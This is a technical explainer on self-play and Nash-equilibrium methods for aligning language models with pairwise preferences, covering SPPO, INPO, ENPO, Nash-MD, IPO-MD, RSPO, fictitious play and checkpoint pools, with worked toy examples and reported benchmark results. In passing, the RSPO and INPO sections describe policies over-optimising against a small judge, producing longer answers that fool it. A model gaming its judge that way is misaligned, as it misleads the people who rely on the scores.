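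The results without cycles were mixed. When a single reward explained the verdicts, SPO learned as fast as the reward-model method or faster. When the experimenters flipped verdicts at random, SPO kept up on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. Swamy and colleagues attribute the worse results to the reward model's advantage of averaging out noise as it learns. They also prove a faster convergence rate, roughly 1/T, for the case where one policy beats every other by more than a fixed margin and the other policies beat each other by less than that margin.

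### SPPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turned the same update into a loss for fine-tuning chat models, under the name SPPO. The logarithm of the update says that log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) should equal ηP(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t. Nobody can compute Z_t for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible answers, so Wu and colleagues replace log Z_t with η/2 and minimise the average of

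$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\eta\big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2$$

over answers from π_t. Here P̂ is an estimated win rate. An answer that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability, and better or worse ones should move up or down. In the first step of the Sunday game, the exact value of log Z_t is 2.549 and the substitute is 2.5. The error is small there but grows quickly with the step size.

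SPPO's loss sets a separate target for each answer. With one pair per prompt, and when the verdict is certain, the targets are +η/2 for the winner and −η/2 for the loser. A pairwise loss such as IPO's sets a target only for the gap between the two answers, so training can widen the gap by lowering the loser's probability while the winner's hardly changes.

The policy wrote five answers to each prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared all of them with each other, and each answer's average result became its win rate. Wu and colleagues then trained on only the best and worst of the five. They ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B-Instruct, and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. The scores were corrected for the judge's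 preference for long answers. The starting model scored 17.11%.

| Round | SPPO | Iterated DPO | Iterated IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.79 | 23.81 | 23.78 |
| 2 | 26.89 | 24.23 | 21.08 |
| 3 | 28.53 | 22.30 | 20.06 |

All three methods compared answers from the latest policy with each other, so the table is evidence about the choice of loss rather than the choice of opponent. The methods scored within about a point of one another after the first round. The scores of the DPO and IPO runs then fell while their answers grew longer.

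Wu and colleagues prove that the average policy converges to the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds, provided η shrinks at that rate and each round finds the exact minimum of the loss. They used η = 1000 in their runs and released the last model rather than an average. At that η, an answer with a win rate of 0.6 has a target probability e^100 times its current one. If such answers make up a tenth of what the policy writes, no policy can meet that target. The loss then mostly sets the direction of training, and the learning rate and number of training steps determine how far the model moves.

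### Online IPO and online DPO

The IPO loss normally takes both answers from a stored dataset. Calandriello and colleagues instead draw both from the current policy, treat them as fixed data when taking the gradient, and call the result online IPO. They prove that its expected gradient equals the self-play gradient in the regularised game, up to a factor of 2/τ.

Each comparison pushes the winner up and the loser down by the same amount. An answer y wins with probability P(y ≻ π) and loses otherwise, so its average push is proportional to P(y ≻ π) − ½. The squared term in the loss adds, on average, a pull of τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) towards the reference. These are the terms in the update of Munos and colleagues, so the gradient vanishes at the regularised equilibrium. Training with this loss on fresh answers therefore reaches the same point as a game-playing algorithm, although the loss makes no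 reference to games. It also uses each comparison to adjust two answers instead of one, which can make the gradient less noisy.

Online DPO does not in general share online IPO's stationary point, as an example with two answers shows. Suppose people prefer the first answer with probability p. Online IPO settles where the first answer's log-ratio to the reference exceeds the second's by (p − ½)/τ, while online DPO settles where this gap is log(p/(1 − p))/τ. The two gaps are equal only when p = ½. For p = 0.7, they are 0.20/τ and 0.85/τ. If the reference gives both answers equally often and τ = 0.1, online IPO gives the preferred answer 88% of the time and online DPO more than 99.9%. This difference does not necessarily mean that online DPO fails, because it solves a different problem. Calandriello and colleagues show that when a single score per answer explains the preferences, the usual RLHF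 solution is a stationary point of online DPO.

On a summarisation task with a 770-million-parameter policy, PaLM 2 judged online IPO's summaries better than online DPO's in 60.8% of comparisons, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across pairs of training seeds. The equivalence is a weaker guide to practice, since the best τ was 1.0 for online IPO but 0.008 for the policy-gradient method of Munos and colleagues, which included a small share of the reference in the opponent. At τ = 1, the ratio of two answers' probabilities under the regularised equilibrium can differ from the ratio under the reference by at most a factor of 2.7. A policy that close to the reference would be unlikely to win by such margins, so the chosen checkpoint was probably some way from the equilibrium.

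### A penalty that stops the circling

Adding the penalty τ KL(π, μ) to the self-play objective changes the mirror-descent step to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t)\big).$$

At every step, the policy first moves part of the way back to the reference and then updates on the scores. In the Sunday game, with η = 5 as before and τ = 0.1, this pull is strong enough to turn the spiral inwards.

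| Step | No penalty | Penalty τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.70, 0.09, 0.21) | (0.68, 0.13, 0.19) |
| 4 | (0.40, 0.04, 0.56) | (0.58, 0.14, 0.28) |
| 8 | (0.02, 0.27, 0.70) | (0.57, 0.18, 0.24) |
| 16 | (0.60, 0.40, 0.00) | (0.58, 0.17, 0.25) |

The policy settles at the regularised equilibrium. A weaker penalty would bring that equilibrium closer to the even mixture, but it would also weaken the policy's pull toward the equilibrium. At τ = 0.008, the policy keeps circling if the step size η is 5, and it settles only if η is below about 1.2.

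Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, built a method called INPO on this step. (They write η for the inverse of the step size, so their formulas look different.) Its loss is the average, over pairs from the current policy with winner y⁺ and loser y⁻, of

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)}-\eta\tau\log\frac{\mu(y^+)}{\mu(y^-)}-(1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(y^+)}{\pi_t(y^-)}-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2.$$

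In the first round π_t is still μ, and the loss is IPO's with penalty strength 1/η. From the second round on, the loss keeps the model close to both the current policy and the reference. Staying close to the current policy limits the size of each update, and staying close to the reference keeps the model from drifting into answers that fool the judge. Training requires only the judge's preference within each pair, whereas SPPO has to estimate every answer's win rate.

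Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for both the last iterate and the average. Each step of size η multiplies the distance KL(π\*, π_t) to the equilibrium π\* by 1 − ητ and adds an overshoot of at most 8C²η², where C is a constant no smaller than one. With a fixed step size, these two effects can balance before the policy reaches the equilibrium. With a step size of 2/(τ(t + 2)), the overshoot shrinks to zero, and the distance after T steps is at most 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)). Their bound on the average policy's duality gap shrinks as 1/√T. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) tightens this rate to 1/T with a look-ahead method.

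Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments for three rounds with τ of about 0.0017 and a constant step size of 200 instead of the shrinking schedule. Even with the shrinking schedule, the last-iterate bound at that τ and T = 3 would allow a KL divergence of nearly three million. The measured results therefore have to be judged without support from the bound.

An SFT version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 16.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Training it with INPO raised the score to 42.6%, with SPPO to 32.8% and with iterated DPO to 28.5%, all using the same pairwise judge. With a reward model as the judge, INPO reached 37.6%. Without the penalty towards μ, INPO scored 41.6% instead of 42.6%, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between runs. Three rounds may be too few for the penalty to matter. In the Sunday game, the penalised and unpenalised policies also differ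 little after two steps and much more later.

### Which answers to compare

The INPO loss matches the mirror-descent step only if both answers in a pair are independent draws from the current policy, π_t. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt, compared them in pairs, and ran one knockout tournament among the winners and another among the losers, for eleven comparisons in all. They then trained on the best answer against the worst. This gives clear preferences with few comparisons, but the selected pairs are not independent draws from π_t, so the proof does not cover them.

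Ordinary sampling has its own weakness, because the policy may go a very long time without writing the best answer. Xie and colleagues had shown this for online DPO, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* extends the result to INPO and general preferences. It constructs a game in which, with 90% probability, INPO's duality gap stays above a constant as long as the batch size times the number of rounds is below roughly 0.025 e^(1/(4τ)). This threshold is about 6,700 at τ = 0.02 and 1.8 billion at τ = 0.01. Self-play changes the policy and therefore the answers being compared, but in this game the policy changes too slowly to find the answers that would beat it.

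The proposed remedy, ENPO, separates the opponent from the choice of answers to compare. It still scores an answer by its win rate against the current policy, but each training pair takes one answer from an earlier version of the policy and one from an explorer. The explorer is a second policy that looks for answers on which the current policy and some plausible alternative disagree most, given the comparisons collected so far. A further term rewards the new policy for keeping its recent answers likely. Xie and colleagues add a term with the opposite sign to online DPO. In ENPO, the explorer does the searching, and the extra term keeps each policy update small.

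The guarantee for ENPO removes the exponential dependence on 1/τ, but the number of samples ENPO needs per round grows as the cube of the round number. DENPO, a version for language models, reduces computation by replacing the search for the explorer with an approximation. In the experiments, DENPO and INPO ran for three rounds from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 28.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the step size increased up to eightfold.

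| Step size η | Penalty τ | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.0025 | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 44.3 ± 0.8 |
| 267 | 0.0025 | 44.2 ± 1.8 | 45.5 ± 0.9 |
| 533 | 0.00125 | 39.6 ± 1.8 | 47.5 ± 2.1 |
| 1,067 | 0.000625 | 26.8 ± 1.6 | 47.9 ± 1.5 |

The spreads are standard deviations over three training runs. At the default step size the two methods score about the same, and DENPO's best setting beats INPO's best by two points. The gap is large only at big step sizes, where INPO ends up scoring below the model it started from. Some of that gap may come from the penalty, which was cut to a quarter of its value as the step size increased.

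This is better evidence about stability than about exploration. At τ = 0.0025, the theoretical lower bound on samples is more than any experiment could collect, yet INPO gained 17 points, so the judge and starting model must have been very different from those in the constructed game. The judge was also a reward model that gives each answer one score, so its preferences contained no cycles, and the circling seen in the Sunday game cannot explain INPO's collapse at large steps.

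## Training against a geometric mixture of policy and reference

Training against the fixed reference is steady but can produce an exploitable policy, and self-play can circle. Munos and colleagues use a blend of the reference and the current policy as the opponent in a method they call Nash-MD (Nash mirror descent). The blend is a geometric mixture with a share β for the reference:

$$m(y)\;\propto\;\pi(y)^{1-\beta}\,\mu(y)^{\beta}.$$

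At β = 0 this is self-play, and at β = 1 the opponent is the reference alone. A geometric mixture multiplies the two models' probabilities, so an answer that either model almost never gives stays rare. Sampling from an ordinary average would mean picking one of the models at random to write the whole answer, so an answer that either model favours would appear often.

### One step of Nash-MD

This mixture already appeared in penalised self-play. There, the policy first moved part of the way back to the reference and then updated on its scores. The point it moved back to is a geometric mixture with β = ητ, the step size times the penalty strength. Nash-MD starts from the same point and also uses it as the opponent:

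$$m_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\tau}\mu(y)^{\eta_t\tau},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;m_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta_t\,P(y\succ m_t)\big).$$

Ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game has P(y ≻ π_t) in the exponent. That is the only difference between the two methods.

Suppose a run of the Sunday game has reached the policy (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), which recommends television too often. The answers' scores depend on how much weight the reference has in the opponent.

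| Reference share β | Opponent (A, B, C) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.20, 0.60) | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | (0.30, 0.26, 0.44) | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | (0.41, 0.29, 0.29) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 1 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Against itself, the policy should recommend reading (B), because B beats C. As the reference's share grows, the opponent recommends the outdoors more often, and C beats that recommendation. The favoured answer switches from B to C at a share of about 0.32, even though the policy already gives C too often.

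The penalty that pulls the policy towards the reference is applied separately from these scores. At β = 0.5 and τ = 0.008, it lowers C's score by about 0.014, too little to stop C from gaining probability. At τ = 0.1, it lowers the score by 0.18, and C loses probability despite its better win rate.

With η = 5 and τ = 0.1, the reference's share is 0.5, and the choice of opponent makes a large difference in a single step. The KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium to the policy starts at 0.37. One step of ordinary mirror descent reduces it to 0.23, and one step of Nash-MD to 0.06. Ordinary mirror descent overshoots, raising B's probability from 0.20 to 0.43 when its equilibrium probability is 0.17.

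### Why the last policy converges

Munos and colleagues prove that the final policy of Nash-MD approaches the equilibrium π\* of the regularised game without averaging past versions. Their proof tracks KL(π\*, π_t) through the two halves of a step.

The first half moves from π_t to the mixture m_t. It multiplies the distance to π\* by 1 − ητ, and it adds or subtracts an amount that depends on how far π\* and m_t each are from the reference:

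$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,m_t)\le(1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_t)+\eta\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\mu)-\mathrm{KL}(m_t,\mu)\big].$$

The second half updates on the scores. By a standard mirror descent result, this changes the distance by at most η(½ − P(π\* ≻ m_t)) plus an overshoot of 2η². The ½ is m_t's win rate against itself, since m_t is both the starting point and the opponent.

Adding the two halves combines the win rate with the two KL terms into the payoff of the regularised game:

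$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_{t+1})\le(1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_t)+\eta\big[\tfrac12-P_\tau(\pi^*\succ m_t)\big]+2\eta^2.$$

The equilibrium never scores below one half in that game, so the bracket is zero or negative and can be dropped. What remains is a contraction and an overshoot. With the step size η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the overshoot shrinks as training goes on, and after T steps

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_T)\le\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

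The proof is short because each step starts from the policy it plays against. If the opponent were π_t, the ½ would become the win rate of m_t against π_t, and the proof would also have to bound that win rate's difference from ½. Ordinary mirror descent can still converge, as the proof for INPO in the previous section showed. Munos and colleagues cite MTPO, a method for multi-turn conversations that uses the ordinary update and has a last-iterate guarantee. Unlike the Nash-MD bound, MTPO's bound on convergence speed depends on the inverse of the smallest probability that the reference gives to any answer, and that inverse is extremely large for answers of a few hundred words.

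### What the bound guarantees at practical settings

With τ = 0.008 and T = 10,000, the values in the summarisation runs, the bound is about 12.5 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). A policy that far from the equilibrium could make a typical equilibrium answer about 270,000 times less likely than the equilibrium does. In the regularised game, the reference cannot win more than half the time against π\*, so π\* is at most 1/(2τ) = 62.5 nats from μ. The guarantee therefore excludes only the largest gaps that were possible before training. In the Sunday game it excludes nothing, because the untrained reference is only 0.24 nats from the equilibrium and the bound would take more than 500,000 steps to fall to that value.

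Convergence can be much faster than the theorem's bound implies. At τ = 0.1, the Sunday policy starts 0.11 nats from the equilibrium, and four steps with the theorem's step sizes bring it within 0.02 nats. The bound after four steps is 160.

With these step sizes, the reference's share of the opponent is η_tτ = 2/(t + 2). At the first step the share is 1, so the opponent is the reference and the policy moves to the penalised optimum against it, which at τ = 0.1 is (0.75, 0.09, 0.15). The share then falls to 2/3, 1/2, and so on, reaching 0.125 after 14 steps and about 0.0002 after 10,000, when the opponent is almost identical to the current policy.

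The practical algorithm, Nash-MD-PG (PG for policy gradient), takes a single gradient step on each batch instead of solving for π_{t+1}, so 10,000 gradient steps amount to less than 10,000 steps of the theorem. It also uses a constant β, tuned separately from τ. Munos and colleagues note that a more faithful version would keep the mixture fixed for several gradient steps before updating it, and they leave a β that decays towards zero to future work. The theorem's penalty carries over exactly, because when the mixture is fixed, the gradient of KL(π, m) equals β times the gradient of KL(π, μ). A single step can therefore penalise distance from the reference directly.

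### Mixing one token at a time

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Sampling from the true mixture would require the sum of π^(1−β)μ^β over every possible answer, and there are far too many answers to sum over. Munos and colleagues mix the next-token distributions instead. At each position, the policy and the reference each produce logits (the raw scores that become token probabilities) based on the answer so far. The algorithm averages these logits with weights 1 − β and β, and draws the next token from the result.

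Mixing token by token produces a different distribution from the true mixture, because each position is rescaled separately. In the Sunday game, suppose A is written as "Go outdoors" and B and C both begin with "Stay in". With the policy (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and β = 0.5, the true mixture gives A a probability of 0.41. Mixing token by token gives "Go" a probability of 0.38 and "Stay in" 0.62. The continuation of "Stay in" is then a book or television with equal probability, so the result is (0.38, 0.31, 0.31).

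The true mixture gives "Stay in" less weight because the models disagree about what comes next. The policy continues with television three times out of four and the reference with a book three times out of four, so neither continuation is likely under both. Token-level mixing does not account for this later disagreement when choosing the opening. The effect is small here, and C still has the best score, with a lead over B of 0.028 instead of 0.049. In long answers the disagreements compound. If each of 300 tokens contributes a rescaling factor of 0.99, the whole answer is about 20 times more likely under token-level mixing, relative to an answer on which the models agree throughout. The convergence proof does not cover this opponent, and Munos and colleagues do not analyse the difference between the two distributions.

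Sampling from the mixture also requires running both the policy and the reference for every token of the opponent's answer. The reference is already in memory for the KL penalty, which needs only one parallel pass over each finished answer, but sampling requires a separate pass for each token. This still takes fewer resources than storing and sampling from every past version of the policy.

### IPO-MD

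Calandriello and colleagues use the mixture with the IPO loss in a method called IPO-MD. Online IPO draws both answers from the current policy, while IPO-MD draws both from the mixture. IPO-MD then uses the preference model to pick the better one and applies the same squared loss, with the reference as anchor. Nash-MD-PG draws only the second answer from the mixture, and its gradient changes only the first answer's probability.

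The two methods calculate the same adjustment for each answer, based on its win rate against the mixture and its log-ratio to the reference. They differ in how much weight each answer gets: Nash-MD-PG weights answers by how often the policy writes them, and IPO-MD by how often the mixture does. The expected gradients therefore point in different directions when β > 0. Both vanish at the same policy, which satisfies

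$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\mu(y)\,\exp\big(P(y\succ m)/\tau\big).$$

The experiments suggest that sharing a fixed point does not guarantee similar results. On summarisation, PaLM 2 rated IPO-MD's answers above Nash-MD-PG's in 60.8% of comparisons (standard deviation 2.6 points across pairs of seeds). However, the fixed points coincide only for equal τ and β, and Calandriello and colleagues tuned each method separately. Mixing the reference into the data did not clearly help IPO. IPO-MD won 48.5% of comparisons with plain online IPO, which is within one standard deviation (2.4 points) of 50%.

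### What a constant reference share converges to

At the fixed point, the policy is the best response to the mixture in the regularised game, so it is generally not an equilibrium of that game. To find out what is, raise both sides of the fixed-point condition to the power 1 − β and multiply by μ^β. The left side becomes the mixture, and the result is

$$m(y)\;\propto\;\mu(y)\,\exp\Big(\frac{P(y\succ m)}{\tau/(1-\beta)}\Big).$$

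This is the equilibrium condition for a penalty of τ/(1 − β), which is twice τ when β = 0.5. Calandriello and colleagues conclude that the mixture, not the trained policy, is the equilibrium of the game with this stronger penalty. The trained policy is farther from the reference than the mixture is, with a log-ratio to the reference 1/(1 − β) times as large, up to a normalizing constant.

The consequences can be large in the Sunday game, even with the small penalty of the summarisation runs, τ = 0.008.

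| β | Mixture at the fixed point | Trained policy | Policy's exploitability | Policy's win rate against μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.35, 0.31, 0.34) | (0.35, 0.31, 0.34) | 0.01 | 0.504 |
| 0.125 | (0.35, 0.31, 0.34) | (0.31, 0.29, 0.39) | 0.02 | 0.507 |
| 0.25 | (0.36, 0.30, 0.34) | (0.27, 0.27, 0.46) | 0.04 | 0.511 |
| 0.5 | (0.37, 0.29, 0.35) | (0.13, 0.16, 0.70) | 0.11 | 0.531 |

The mixture stays close to the even split in every row. Since the reference recommends the outdoors too often and television too rarely, the policy has to recommend the outdoors too rarely and television too often to balance it. At β = 0.5, the mixture is hard to beat, but the policy alone loses to B 61% of the time. Lowering τ does not remove the distortion. As τ approaches zero at β = 0.5, the mixture approaches the even split and the policy becomes proportional to 1/μ, or (0.11, 0.22, 0.67). A developer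 could deploy the mixture instead of the policy, but would then have to run two models for every user.

This distortion depends on the preference cycle. If one answer beats all the others, the mixture and the policy both concentrate on it as τ shrinks. The distortion is also small when the reference's share of the mixture is small. Munos and colleagues got their best results in summarisation runs with shares between 0.125 and 0.375.

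Keeping some of the reference in the opponent also makes training more stable. When the policy changes, the mixture's log-probabilities change by only 1 − β times as much (again, apart from rescaling), so the scores change less and the policy is less likely to overshoot. For example, in the Sunday game with a constant-share mixture as the opponent and τ = 0.008, penalised mirror descent converges from near its fixed point if the step size is below about 1.2 at β = 0, or about 4.8 at β = 0.5. The theorem's schedule avoids the distortion by letting β shrink to zero, but the step size has to shrink with it.

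### RSPO

In *RSPO* (regularised self-play policy optimisation), Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) keep the current policy as the opponent and use the reference only in the penalty. Their loss is the SPPO loss from the previous section plus one term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\eta\big(P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2\Big]+\lambda R(\pi,\mu).$$

R can be any of several measures of distance from the reference, and λ sets its weight. Nash-MD penalises the reverse KL, KL(π, μ). The forward KL, KL(μ, π), is large when the policy rarely gives answers that the reference often gives. Tang and colleagues also tried the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster than the reverse KL when the policy gives an answer much more often than the reference does.

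Tang and colleagues object that Nash-MD needs a special sampling procedure and that its derivation works only for reverse KL. Sampling from two models does take extra computation. The restriction to reverse KL applies to the theorem, because the geometric mixture comes from adding two reverse KL penalties, one towards the current policy and one towards the reference. A developer could still use a mixture opponent with a different penalty, but the convergence proof would no longer apply.

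RSPO has its own last-iterate guarantee: the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ per step. The guarantee requires a penalty at least as strongly curved as the entropy function. Reverse KL meets this condition, alone or combined with forward KL, but forward KL alone does not. The step size η must also be no larger than the penalty weight τ. With both at 0.008, the bound takes about 10,800 steps to halve. SPPO's default step size is 1,000, and the penalty weights listed for the RSPO experiments run from 0.01 to 1. If the runs kept that default, as the paper's description suggests, they were far outside the theorem's range.

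The experiments followed SPPO's setup, with the same Mistral starting model and the same judge, PairRM. The table gives length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Round | SPPO, no penalty | Reverse KL | Reverse and forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.79 | 25.52 | 23.16 | 26.70 |
| 2 | 26.89 | 32.26 | 27.91 | 28.78 |
| 3 | 28.53 | 34.21 | 35.44 | 29.97 |

The penalty made little difference in the first round, when the policy was still close to the reference, but by the third it added six to seven points for the two versions that included reverse KL. Tang and colleagues also repeated the SPPO run and extended it to nine rounds. The score peaked at 29.17 in the third round and fell to 22.94 by the eighth, while the average answer almost doubled in length between the first round and the ninth. They attribute the decline to over-optimisation, in which the policy learns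 to produce answers that an inaccurate judge scores highly. This is plausible because PairRM is a small model, but other kinds of instability could cause the same decline.

Tuning and run-to-run variation account for some of the gain. The repeated SPPO run scored 26.36 in its first round, compared with 24.79 in the original run. Reducing the weight on forward KL from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the combined penalty's third-round score from 35.44 to 32.24. The benefit also varied with the starting model. The best penalty raised the SPPO score from 38.77 to 43.66 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but only from 50.54 to 51.83 on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. In the INPO experiments, removing the penalty had lowered the score by only one point after three rounds.

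PairRM ranked the best Mistral model's answers above SPPO's in 57% of comparisons. It ranked them above SimPO's in half, although SimPO, which trains on stored pairs, scored about three points lower on AlpacaEval.

Tang and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt overlap. After three rounds, the overlap score was 0.758 for SPPO and 0.691 with a reverse KL penalty, so the penalised model gave more varied answers. They suggest that the reference already had several good ways of answering, and that staying close to it preserved them.

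The main comparisons are with SPPO, iterated DPO and SimPO, not with Nash-MD. They are evidence that a penalty for moving away from the reference can improve self-play, but they don't show whether it is better to use the reference only in the penalty or in the opponent as well.

### The Nash-MD trainer in TRL

Hugging Face's *TRL*, an open-source library for fine-tuning language models, includes a Nash-MD trainer. The library's index lists the trainer as an experimental online method that supports vLLM, software for generating text quickly.

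Hugging Face's TRL library and the papers use different parameter names. According to the *TRL documentation*, `beta` is the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference, which the papers call τ. The papers' β, the reference's share of the opponent, corresponds to `mixture_coef`, which the documentation describes as the coefficient for mixing the logits of the model and the reference. Copying a paper's β into `beta` would therefore change the penalty's weight and leave the opponent unchanged. One summarisation run used β = 0.125 and τ = 0.008, so this mistake would make the penalty about 16 times the intended weight.

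The trainer accepts either a reward model, which rules out preference cycles, or a judge that compares answers directly. Both `beta` and `mixture_coef` are normally constant, as in the published runs, but a user can pass a list of values to change them during training. Lowering `mixture_coef` towards zero this way would come closer to the theorem's schedule.

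## Training against averages and pools of past versions

Self-play without a penalty keeps circling, but the average of the policies it passes through approaches the equilibrium. One response is to make that average the opponent. Fictitious play does this by making each new policy the best response to the uniform mixture of all earlier ones. Munos and colleagues write it for the comparison game as

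$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi P(\pi\succ\bar\pi_t),\qquad \bar\pi_t=\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}\pi_s.$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that fictitious play gets its name because each player acts as if its opponents followed a fixed strategy, although they are adapting too. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) traces the method to Brown in 1951 and the first convergence proof to Robinson in the same year. The proof shows that the average policy converges, but it does not cover the newest policy.

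### Fictitious play in the Sunday game

The first best response, to μ, is to always answer C. Averaging that with μ gives a mixture that recommends television too often, so the following best responses are B, B again, and then A.

| Policies in the average | Average (A, B, C) | Best response | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (μ alone) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | C | 0.060 |
| 2 | (0.30, 0.15, 0.55) | B | 0.050 |
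| 3 | (0.20, 0.43, 0.37) | B | 0.033 |
| 4 | (0.15, 0.58, 0.28) | A | 0.060 |
| 11 | (0.33, 0.21, 0.46) | B | 0.027 |
| 22 | (0.44, 0.33, 0.23) | C | 0.021 |
| 100 | (0.31, 0.34, 0.35) | B | 0.009 |

The best response is C once, B twice, A three times, C four times, and so on, because a longer history takes more new policies to shift. Exploitability falls roughly as 0.09 divided by the square root of the number of policies, so it takes about 90 of them to get below 0.01. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* notes that the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially in larger games.

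Every policy after μ in the sequence always gives a single answer and has an exploitability of 0.20, so the newest policy never improves and a developer would have to deploy the whole collection of policies.

Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference μ makes the response to the average proportional to μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π̄_t)/τ), so the response changes smoothly as the average does. If the average settles at the regularised equilibrium, the newest policy settles there too, because the response to that equilibrium is the equilibrium itself. At τ = 0.1, the first response is (0.75, 0.09, 0.15) and the fourth is (0.58, 0.13, 0.29), already close to the equilibrium at (0.58, 0.17, 0.25).

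Fictitious play is also closer to ordinary self-play than it looks. Adding up T steps of unpenalised mirror descent from μ, each against the current policy, gives

$$\pi_{T+1}(y)\;\propto\;\mu(y)\,\exp\big(\eta T\,P(y\succ\bar\pi_T)\big).$$

After T steps of exact self-play with step size η, the policy is the best response to the average of all past policies, with a penalty of 1/(ηT). Exact self-play therefore responds to its whole history without storing any of it, but it keeps cycling because the penalty shrinks as T grows. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami et al., 2024) cites earlier work that proves a general link of this kind. The link holds only if every update is solved exactly, and training a language model for a few gradient steps per batch does not solve it exactly.

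### What old versions cost

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the hundred policies in the last row of the table would take up 1.4 terabytes. That much disk space is affordable, but sampling is harder because each version has to be in a processor's memory while it generates responses.

Saving old answers takes less storage than saving old models. The policy already generates an answer to each prompt during self-play, and a later version can compete against that answer. This approximates the average opponent only for prompts that the run revisits, since a new prompt has no past answers. With few saved answers per prompt, the policy could also learn to beat those particular answers.

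### Nash-EMA

Munos and colleagues propose Nash-EMA, a version that needs only one extra model. The opponent is a model whose parameters are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's past parameters. The anchor is still μ.

Their description and their formula disagree. The text describes a recursive average of past parameters, but the printed formula is

$$\bar\theta_t=(1-\beta)\,\theta_t+\beta\,\theta_0,$$

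which mixes the current parameters with the initial ones and leaves out everything in between. The usual recursion has the previous average in place of the initial parameters:

$$\bar\theta_t=(1-\beta)\,\theta_t+\beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}.$$

The recursion and the printed formula agree at β = 0, which is self-play, and at β = 1, where the opponent stays at the initial model, but they differ greatly in between. Munos and colleagues tried β = 0.999, 0.9995 and 0.9999 in runs of 10,000 steps. Under the recursion, these values average over roughly the last 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 steps, which is a sensible range. Under the printed formula, the opponent would stay at least 99.9% initial model throughout, and all three runs would be nearly identical to training against the fixed initial model. Yet the model trained with β = 0.999 beat the one trained with β = 1 in 74% of comparisons, so the printed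 formula is probably a mistake.

Averaging the parameters of past versions can produce a different policy from picking one of them at random. Suppose the parameters are the log-probabilities of the three Sunday answers, and training has produced versions with probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.09, 0.90). Picking a version at random gives (0.455, 0.09, 0.455). Averaging their parameters gives (0.34, 0.32, 0.34), which recommends reading about a third of the time, although each version did so only 9% of the time. C wins 57% of comparisons against the random mixture, which gives training a clear direction, whereas every answer wins about half against the averaged-parameter model.

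When the parameters are this simple, averaging them gives a geometric mixture of the policies, and the printed formula would reproduce the opponent in Nash-MD. A neural network's parameters affect its answers in more complicated ways. Munos and colleagues state that the averaged model is not guaranteed to match the mixture of past policies, but they cite deep-learning work suggesting that it may be a reasonable first-order approximation. That is most plausible when the versions are close together, as they are over a short stretch of training.

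An EMA also gives older policies less weight, while fictitious play weights every past policy equally. If the policy's cycle is longer than the period the average covers, the opponent is just a delayed copy of the policy. Munos and colleagues' convergence theorem covers Nash-MD but not Nash-EMA.

### Pools of checkpoints

With a pool, the trainer saves a copy of the policy at intervals and draws opponents from the saved copies. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a pool for simulated robots that compete one against one at sumo, fencing, air hockey and boxing. Training adds a checkpoint every 2,000 updates and runs 4,096 matches in parallel. Giving each match its own opponent would take too much memory, so the trainer splits the matches into ten groups, each sharing one frozen opponent for 200 updates. Only the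 current policy and ten old ones have to be in memory at once.

The main choice is how often to draw recent opponents. Rho and colleagues draw the newest checkpoint with probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and spread the remaining probability evenly over the older ones. After 70,000 updates the pool holds about 35 checkpoints, so if the newest has probability 0.7, each older one comes up less than 1% of the time.

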